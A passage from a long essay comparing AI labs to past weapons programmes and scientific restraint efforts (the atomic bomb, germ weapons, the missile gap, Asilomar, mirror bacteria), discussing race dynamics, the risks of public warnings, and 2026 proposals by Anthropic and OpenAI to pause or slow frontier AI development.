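Governments also have more power over biodefense than over AI. The CDC could halt research at Texas A&M and Fort Detrick, whereas an American company needs no licence to train a frontier model. Anthropic's outside evaluators can criticise the company but can't close it. The good results of ordinary biodefense are therefore weak evidence of what unlicensed companies would achieve.

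The lesson about insiders carries over most directly to AI labs. If the FBI was right about Ivins, a skilled employee who was authorized to be in the laboratory carried out the worst known attack from within biodefense. After May 2025, Anthropic's theft safeguards were not required to stop that kind of insider.

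## How fear of a rival and public warnings spread weapons programmes

Weapons programmes are a better guide to races than biodefense laboratories are, because governments started several of these programmes mainly because they feared a particular enemy would develop the weapon first.

Alarm can spread a dangerous technology in two ways. People who fear a rival's programme may start their own, which then frightens others into doing the same. Public warnings may also teach someone who had never considered the technology that it is possible and powerful. A company can avoid frightening rivals by staying out of the field, but someone who only writes about the technology can still spread it.

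### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in his 1950 article *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Countries have no authority above them to keep them safe, so each one arms to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less safe and arm too, which leaves everyone more frightened than before. This can happen even if nobody wants a war, because no government can be sure what the others intend.

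In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis asked why the problem is worse at some times than at others. He thought it depended on whether attacking was easier than defending, and on whether countries could tell each other's defensive weapons from offensive ones:

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive weapons look alike | Even peaceful countries have to arm, and they frighten each other | Arming worries the neighbours, but everyone can still be fairly safe |
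| They look different | Peaceful countries can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may pay | Nobody has much to fear |

The strength of each side's response matters too. Suppose one country builds 100 missiles, and from then on each country builds *r* missiles for every one the other adds. Together they end up with

100 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 100/(1 − *r*)

missiles. That comes to 200 if each side answers half of what the other builds, and 1,000 if it answers nine tenths. If each side answers every missile with another, the building never stops. Real governments don't follow such a simple rule, but many arguments about arms races, including the one over AI, are really about the size of *r*.

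Jervis also described the opposite danger, that restraint will embolden a rival that is arming for conquest, as Britain's concessions emboldened Hitler in the 1930s. A government therefore needs to know why its rival is building weapons, which is much harder for spies to discover than how many it has.

### The German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. He helped draft a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Albert Einstein signed. Einstein wrote that extremely powerful bombs might be possible. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, which suggested that it might already be working on such a bomb.

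The letter had little immediate effect. Roosevelt set up a committee with an initial budget of $6,000. Britain did more to get the work going. In 1940 two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who feared that Germany was ahead, concluded that a bomb was practical. A British committee agreed the next year, and its report helped persuade Washington to start what became the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion.

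By early 1942 the German army had decided that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war. German physicists kept working on a reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies did not learn this until November 1944, when an American scientific mission followed the troops into Strasbourg and found papers that showed how little the Germans had done. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the mission's scientists, later recalled that when he told an army officer it was wonderful that the United States would not have to use its own bomb, the officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

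Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the bomb project so that the Allies could deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this some 40 years later and did not vouch for the exact words, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had seen Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge.

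Rotblat had also begun to suspect that the Germans were unlikely to be ahead, since the bomb was taking the Americans so long. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up on the bomb long before, he resigned, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

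Rotblat asked colleagues who, like him, had joined out of fear of Germany why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. None of these reasons depended on Germany, so they still applied after the news that Germany had no bomb. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

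The Soviet Union noticed the project while it was still secret. Soviet spies reported on the British work in 1941. The following spring a young physicist, Georgy Flyorov, wrote to Stalin that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which he took as a sign that they were working on a bomb. Stalin approved a small programme. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, he put his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a much larger one, which tested a bomb in August 1949. President Truman responded by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union built one as well.

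The Americans raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Germany never built one, but Stalin now had an American bomb to fear. Other countries would probably have built atomic bombs eventually, since physicists in several of them had seen the possibility by 1940. But without the fear of Hitler, it is hard to imagine any government spending $2 billion on an unproven weapon so soon.

### Germ weapons against Germany

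Germany had used germs against horses and other animals in the First World War, so Britain had some reason to suspect it of planning worse. In 1934 the journalist Henry Wickham Steed published documents that supposedly showed German agents had secretly prepared for germ warfare in Paris and London. Historians have since doubted that the documents were genuine. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) describes how Maurice Hankey, the secretary to the British cabinet, used intelligence reports about Germany to press for British research. The government set up a committee in October 1936, which worked on defence until the war began in 1939 and then on weapons as well.

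Britain planned to infect German cattle with anthrax in retaliation for a German attack. Its tests contaminated a Scottish island so badly that the government did not declare it safe until 1990. The United States began a formal programme in 1943 that employed about 4,000 people. It based the programme at Camp Detrick in Maryland (now Fort Detrick), where Bruce Ivins would work on anthrax vaccines decades later.

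In 1939 France was preparing to breed potato beetles in large numbers as a weapon against crops. Germany developed the same ability after it invaded France, which gave Britain and the United States a reason to develop it too.

Germany's germ programme was small and scattered, and the country's leaders never made it a priority. American intelligence officers concluded after the war that Hitler had personally opposed germ weapons. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* suggests he more likely feared retaliation or found the weapons impractical. The Allied programmes may have helped deter him, but only if he feared retaliation and knew or suspected that they existed.

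Japan did have a large germ programme, although the Allies knew little about it during the war. Victory removed the Japanese and German threats, but neither Britain nor the United States stopped its own programme. American officials gave the leaders of the Japanese programme immunity from prosecution in return for the results of their experiments on prisoners. Britain said it would end its offensive research in 1959, and President Nixon renounced germ weapons in 1969.

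Soviet officials did not believe Nixon and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their work better, according to Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the Soviet programme and defected in 1992. In the 1970s the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning germ weapons, then greatly expanded its own programme. It had been studying these weapons since the 1920s, so American work can't have been the original cause, but the memory of American work made American restraint harder to believe.

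### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead as far as the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. President Eisenhower doubted it, partly because he had seen photographs from spy flights that he had to keep secret.

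Satellite photographs largely settled the question. In September 1961 the US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four missiles ready for use, and the United States had around 40. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who had believed in the missile gap, later recalled telling his colleagues that the gap was about ten to one in America's favour.

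Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, but the United States kept building. By 1967 it had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. In a speech that year, McNamara said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He blamed an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side prepares for what the other might do.

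Khrushchev tried to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his weakness. By about 1970 his successors had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles. That looks like Herz's spiral, except that the American total had stopped growing in 1967 while the Soviet total kept rising. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, complained in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The missile totals are consistent with Soviet leaders catching up with an American force that false fears had made too large, but also with their wanting to be ahead whatever the Americans did.

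### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, founded Japan's germ-weapons programme and ran Unit 731, which experimented on prisoners in occupied Manchuria and killed perhaps 3,000 of them. He is often said to have got the idea from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but not their development. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Ishii read the Japanese delegation's report on the treaty and reasoned that nobody would have banned germ weapons unless they had great potential. After studying what other countries were doing, he also argued that Japan would fall behind without a programme.

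There is little evidence for this story. Tsuneishi (2005), who has studied the unit for decades, reports only that "it is said" that the Protocol convinced Ishii, in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*. Ishii was an ambitious nationalist who stood to gain from a new kind of weapon, and he had spent two years visiting research laboratories in Europe and America. He set up his own in 1932, seven years after the Protocol, when Japan had just occupied Manchuria and he could work there out of sight. Germany's attacks on horses had already shown that an army might use germs. Ishii may have already wanted to develop germ weapons and used the treaty to argue for them.

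Ishii's inference from the ban also proved largely wrong. His unit's deadliest attack on a Chinese city, at Ningbo in 1940, killed 106 people, and Tsuneishi judges it a military failure. A few months later Ishii admitted to his superior that spreading disease on purpose was harder than he had thought. In 1942, according to a captured Japanese medic, the unit's weapons made more than 10,000 Japanese soldiers ill and killed over 1,700. The army's general staff then lost confidence in the weapons. The total harm to the Chinese is much less certain, and *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* puts casualties across Asia anywhere from tens to hundreds of thousands.

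Even if the Protocol did inspire Ishii, signing it was probably not a mistake. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, argues that by making these weapons disreputable, the treaty laid the foundations for banning them completely decades later. A fair assessment of the Protocol would weigh Unit 731 against the programmes that governments never started or later gave up because of it, though nobody knows how many there were.

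### A message on a computer in Kabul

The evidence that warnings attracted al-Qaeda to germ weapons is more direct. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for The Wall Street Journal, bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said had come from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. They contained a message dated 15 April 1999 to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, which *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) quotes. Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons, and wrote that despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to produce. The next month he and Atif started a programme with a budget of between $2,000 and $4,000.

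Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had little reason to invent this. But he can't have been entirely right about his own organisation. The structure al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, thought the interest came from Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Terrorists might copy one another even if no official mentioned the danger.

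Pita and Gunaratna suggest that Zawahiri was thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. After the invasion of Afghanistan, someone reportedly found a photograph there of Cohen with the bag. This fits their suggestion, but Zawahiri did not name Cohen.

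The weapons were hard to produce. The first scientist Zawahiri recruited could not obtain what he needed and complained about a lack of money, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon his laboratory when the Americans invaded Afghanistan in 2001. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had got further than intelligence agencies first thought, but al-Qaeda never used a weapon from the programme.

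The biological-weapons specialist Milton Leitenberg wrote in 2005 that the people warning about bioterrorism had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk for a decade, as Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) reports. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, he thought al-Qaeda was far behind Aum Shinrikyo, which had itself failed with germ weapons despite great effort. On his account, the warnings made germ weapons sound much easier than they were, which attracted Zawahiri and then led him to waste his time. An accurate warning about something that really was easy could do far more harm.

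### False alarms that people remember

People who warn against racing tend to choose examples in which the fear of a rival proved false. Haydn Belfield's 2022 essay *Are You Really in a Race?*, addressed to people worried about AI, relies on the German bomb and the missile gap. Both cases are famous partly because the fear was false, so they can't be used to estimate how often such fears are false.

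Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953, four years after it actually tested one. Western governments did not learn how large the Soviet germ programme was until scientists began to defect in 1989. But in 2001 American officials counted 13 countries with offensive germ programmes, and later took Iraq, Libya and Cuba off the list. Calculating a rate would require a full list of such fears, including those that proved justified and those that governments ignored.

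Warnings are even harder to count, because someone who hears one and does nothing leaves no record. If Ishii and Zawahiri were the only people who got the idea of a weapons programme from a public warning, one warning in ten backfired if there were 20 in total, and one in a thousand if there were 2,000. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. His warning may have helped keep the number down, since he was arguing for a treaty to limit nuclear tests.

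### Readers who became builders

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned since the early 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought similar arguments to a much larger audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Some of their readers went on to found AI companies. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a 2015 blog post, a few months before he helped start OpenAI, Sam Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject.

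On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduces the post, presents it as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had recently blamed people like Altman for endangering humanity. Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for accelerating AGI, because Altman thought it was safest to start early and progress slowly.

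Altman's specific claims are more believable than his general one. Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, DeepMind's early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had helped found. Altman was also well placed to know why he started OpenAI. But his emails to Musk in 2015 were mostly about Google, and Yudkowsky built none of the models that made AGI seem close. It seems fair to say that Yudkowsky's warnings helped the first labs find founders and money, but not that he did more than the people who designed the transformer or paid for the chips.

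People who warned about AI wrote that general intelligence was achievable and that whoever built it would have enormous power. Zawahiri drew a similar lesson from warnings about germs, but he wanted to kill people, while the AI founders mostly wanted to prevent a disaster. Because of the warnings, the founders feared whoever else might be building AI, and each new lab gave its competitors more to fear.

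Bostrom had recognised the risk of spreading ideas in this way in a 2011 paper on information hazards. He described an "attention hazard", which arises when people draw attention to a dangerous idea, even one that others could already have found. He published *Superintelligence* three years later, presumably because he thought the warning was worth the risk. The book also persuaded many people to work on AI safety without building anything, and some of them now advise governments. Saying nothing might not have kept the idea quiet either, since Flyorov inferred from others' silence that they were building a bomb.

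### Talking about a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. People who think they are in a race have less patience for discussing risks, and they come to see foreign researchers as enemies instead of colleagues. The talk may also start a real race, in which developers neglect safety and the winner could gain far too much power. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh recommended describing AI as a project in which all countries have a common interest.

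Nobody has measured how much such language matters. Fernández Domingos and Han cite the concern, but their experiment tested only how players responded to a competitor's moves, not to statements about the competitor.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the security dilemma to the United States and China. If one country might dominate the world by building superintelligence first, the other has to fear its rival's every advance, whatever the rival intends. AI also fits fairly well into the most dangerous of Jervis's four cases, in which attackers have the advantage and offensive weapons can't be told apart from defensive ones. A model that finds security flaws can help its owner repair them or exploit them, though nobody knows whether advanced AI will favour attackers or defenders.

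Many Americans already speak as if the race had begun. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is racing in the same sense. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders don't openly talk about getting to superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues quote ÓhÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe the story, but technology companies also gain from it because they can use it to argue against regulation. The American air force similarly favoured high estimates of Soviet missiles and wanted more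 missiles of its own.

Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed some advanced chips to go to China. But they warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing.

### Amodei on China

Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that cooperating with China would buy time to make AI safe, but he used terms such as "authoritarian", "grave danger" and "militarily existential" for China. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, objected to this language in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). Falcucci thinks it unrealistic to expect a government to negotiate with people who describe it like that. He worries at least as much that Western countries, already anxious about falling behind, may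 refuse to cooperate if they think of China mainly as an enemy.

He accepts that Amodei may be right about the threat and that the case for limiting chip exports may be sound, but he objects to the emphasis. He would rather begin with what both countries stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei mentions. He cites a study that found people less willing to cooperate against a common threat after hearing an adversary described negatively. He admits that the study tested members of the public, not the leaders who would make the decision.

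Shaya Zarkesh made a similar complaint about Anthropic's attitude to China after working there. But governments have reached agreements despite much worse insults. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, and four years later he signed a treaty with it that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. Amodei can also hardly explain why he wants to limit chip exports without saying what he fears China would do with the chips. Chinese officials probably pay more attention to the export limits and the enormous sums American companies spend on computing than to how he describes China.

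### If China builds it anyway

Amodei's defenders can reply that China has a large AI industry whatever Americans say about it. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, before Anthropic existed and more than five years before ChatGPT. The founder of DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese AI companies, has said that the company's goal is AGI. If Chinese developers would go just as fast without an American race, then *r* is close to zero, and an American slowdown would only give up the lead.

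Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this argument further in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a lead large enough to give it time to make superintelligence safe, and then to negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. They argue that China might attack before it fell too far behind, and that an American government that won the race might not care much about safety or might use the technology to rule its own people.

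The existence of a Chinese AI programme also doesn't settle the more important question of whether China's government is trying to reach superintelligence before anyone else. Germany did have a uranium project in 1942, and the Soviet Union did have intercontinental missiles in 1961, but the Americans were badly wrong about the size and speed of both programmes. China could likewise have many excellent AI companies without its government making such an attempt.

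Some of China's effort may have been a response to DeepMind, one of the safety-minded labs. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China, described DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as China's "Sputnik moment". AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and China's Ke Jie, then the world's top player, in May 2017. The Chinese government published its plan two months after the second match. Officials must have begun drafting it earlier, and China also had good economic reasons to want AI. But if Kai-Fu Lee is even partly right, DeepMind's Go victories did more to stir up Chinese competition than anyone's description of China as a threat.

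American intelligence agencies corrected their mistake about Soviet missiles within a few years because satellites could photograph launch sites. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that even its developers measure its abilities imprecisely. A satellite can show how big a data centre is, but not how capable the model inside it is. If the United States or China misjudges how fast the other is moving, it could take much longer to discover the mistake.

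## When alarmed experts chose not to build

People who fear a technology can also refuse to build it and try to persuade others to hold back. The founders of AI labs had that choice, and earlier attempts at restraint give some idea of how good an alternative it was.

| Case | Who had to agree | Who could break ranks | What restraint cost | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939–40 | A few physics groups in America, Britain and France | Any one of them | Credit for a great discovery | Not in 1939; largely from mid-1940 |
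| American germ weapons, 1969 | President Nixon | Only his own officials | A weapon of doubtful use | Yes, almost entirely |
| The germ-weapons treaty, from 1972 | Every government that signed | Any of them, in secret | The same weapon | No, because of the Soviet Union |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A few hundred biologists | Any well-equipped laboratory | About seven months' delay to some experiments | Yes |
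| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | The few groups able to work towards them, and their funders | A handful now, more later | A distant research goal | So far |

### Szilard's campaign for silence

Early in 1939 Leo Szilard saw that if a splitting uranium atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms, and a bomb might be possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was looking for the same neutrons, and raised the idea of not publishing such results. In March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi, running separate experiments at Columbia University, each found about two neutrons per split atom. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay his paper.

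British physicists were willing to help, but Joliot-Curie refused. His group had already published its first result and the American press was reporting similar work, so he thought silence was pointless. On 22 April, *Nature* published his group's estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. By the end of the month, two groups of German physicists had written to their government about the uses of uranium. The Germans might have written anyway, since the discovery of fission was public, but one laboratory's refusal had ended Szilard's attempt to keep the research secret within weeks.

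Szilard had more success in stopping publication in 1940, when much of Europe was at war. Fermi withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. That summer American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee set up by the physicist Gregory Breit, which could hold them back. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a discouraging result from graphite that was probably impure, and the Germans relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. The silence also backfired by alerting Georgy Flyorov in the Soviet Union. Szilard was trying to stop only publication, and at the same time he was urging Roosevelt to support American uranium research.

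### Nixon and the Soviet breach

Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up germ weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research, without waiting for other countries to agree. Advisers, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had argued that germs were unreliable in battle and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also thought American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Army destroyed its stockpile over the next few years, but a Senate inquiry learned in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the order.

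The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was meant to get every other country to do the same, but it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and, within about two years, set up a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat to hide new weapons research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including Meselson, found this explanation plausible for years. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

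This is the hardest case for anyone who wants AI developers to agree to stop. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, broke it on an enormous scale for nearly two decades, and other governments could not prove it. Soviet leaders may also have been less convinced of American restraint than Washington assumed. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had fed Soviet intelligence false reports that a secret American programme was still running.

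But the breach did the United States little harm, because the country still had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union never found a use for its biological weapons that was worth risking a nuclear reply. A country that stopped developing AI might have no such protection. People on both sides of the argument expect the most capable AI to give its owner great power, so a secret breach would be much more tempting, and much more dangerous to those who kept their word.

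### Asilomar and mirror bacteria

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other American scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off some experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from viruses that might cause cancer. Berg had already postponed one of his own after another biologist objected. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to risks. The National Institutes of Health turned the rules into guidelines in 1976.

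Nobody seems to have broken the pause. It was short, and most of the biologists depended on public funders who could punish them. The later guidelines were harder to enforce. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the government had not yet approved for such work. By then insulin was commercially valuable, and the guidelines did not bind private companies. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should raise such concerns as early as possible, because it is too late once corporate scientists dominate a field.

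The fears of 1974 turned out to be exaggerated, so Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to wait but not that waiting prevented a disaster. Soviet biologists attended the conference while their government was preparing to use the same techniques for weapons.

Mirror bacteria are a more recent case. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should make one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that work.

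They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and did not ask anyone to stop making mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror cells, but its advice is not binding. Researchers still disagree about where to stop. Some chemists want to build a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, which would make drug research easier but also bring a mirror cell closer. Nobody had announced a mirror bacterium by late 2026, but this is weak evidence that the promise not to build one is working, since building one was expected to take at least ten years anyway.

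### Could AI have been like this?

When Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind in 2010, AGI resembled mirror bacteria in that few people were trying to build it, nobody was selling it, and most of the danger lay years ahead. The field would have lost very little if they had refused to build it. But the biologists could name the organism they wanted nobody to make, without restricting useful related work. Nobody in 2010 knew which line of AI research would lead to AGI. Most AI researchers also did not take the danger seriously, so an appeal like Berg's would have lacked the signatures that made his influential.

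By 2026 many leading researchers did take it seriously, but restraint had become very expensive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. If Berg was right about corporate scientists, the best time for an agreement had passed before most people saw the need for one.

### What else the founders could have done

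Critics think the founders should have done safety research that needed no frontier model, campaigned for legal limits, or refused to work on capabilities and urged others to refuse. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, written before ChatGPT, weighs some of these options. It compares the AI safety movement to environmentalists who go to the same parties as oil executives and think of themselves as part of one "fossil fuel community". It also notes that regulation has effectively stopped whole industries before, such as genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in the United States.

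He still advises against a campaign to shame the labs, because it would mostly slow the companies that respond to shaming. He asks whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using invented dates. He admits that his answer might change if the delay were 30 years instead of four. He also says that the labs pay for good safety research and give their safety teams access to the newest models, and that they might stop doing both if the movement turned against them.

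That is a reasonable argument for not attacking a careful lab that already leads the field, but a much weaker one for founding such a lab. In 2010 there was no careful leader to protect, and by the time the essay appeared, the companies the movement could not risk slowing down were its own.

Outsiders can do some useful safety research. METR helped invent scaling policies without building a frontier model. But Pachocki says practical progress on alignment has mostly been intertwined with progress in AI itself. For example, training on human feedback was key to the first AI assistants, and researchers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing.

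Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that supports him. Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing power. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. An outside group could afford that much computing power, but the experiment could not have been run until someone had built Claude.

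Amodei weakens this argument for Anthropic's early years. In September he wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. If he is right, Anthropic's safety researchers can't have learned much about those dangers from the models it built in 2022 and 2023. Its early entry then has to be justified mainly by the influence and experience it gained for later.

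Outsiders have often lacked influence. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training, but no leading lab stopped. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international framework able to slow AI development. Axios reports that OpenAI helped to shape the petition's wording and that Altman had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. But companies can use the same access to resist limits. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, criticised OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states.

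Some insiders have had more effect by leaving. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project quietly and the work went on without him, but when Jacob Coxon publicly left Anthropic, one of its senior safety researchers endorsed his warning within days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also spoke out, and Fortune (2025) reported his view that rivals' corner-cutting "pushes all to speed up". All three had worked for the organisations they left, so their cases don't show that someone who had never joined would get the same hearing.

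### The attempts to slow down together in 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a way to pause the whole field. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. Anthropic expected to slow or stop its own work if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. Several rich labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark warn that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. They add that one lab could pause alone immediately, but this would mostly change who was in front.

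The timing of Anthropic's call for a pause made some people suspicious. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) and Nolan both pointed out that the company had announced its confidential filing for a share sale only days earlier. Less than four months before the call, Anthropic had also dropped its own promise to pause. The suspicion in Shanghai matters because a pause on Anthropic's terms would require Chinese developers to believe the offer was sincere.

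OpenAI's leaders moved closer to the same position after the attack on Hugging Face. On 6 September Pachocki proposed turning the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into widely mandated standards that a model must meet before development continues. Auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce the standards. In the same essay he said OpenAI was concentrating its research on recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Two days later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected the idea, saying "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause."

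Amodei published a three-step plan on 12 September. Anthropic took the first step on its own by adopting embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei conceded that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even if they all want to slow down.

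He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. An agreement among American companies alone would struggle to provide that much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Suppose their lead is *L* months, and they agree to work at a fraction *f* of their normal speed while Chinese labs carry on as before. The Chinese labs catch up after *L*/(1 − *f*) months. By then the agreement has delayed American progress by

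(1 − *f*) × *L*/(1 − *f*) = *L* months.

Slowing down gently makes the agreement last longer but doesn't gain more time before China takes the lead. With a lead of six to twelve months, American companies could reach at most the bottom of Amodei's range. They could gain more time if Chinese labs slowed down too, either because they depend on copying American models or because limits on chip exports held them back.

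### A shared measure of progress

The most concrete proposal came from OpenAI on 22 November. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the word or piece of a word that comes next in a text. If it gives the tokens that actually appear the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its training loss is

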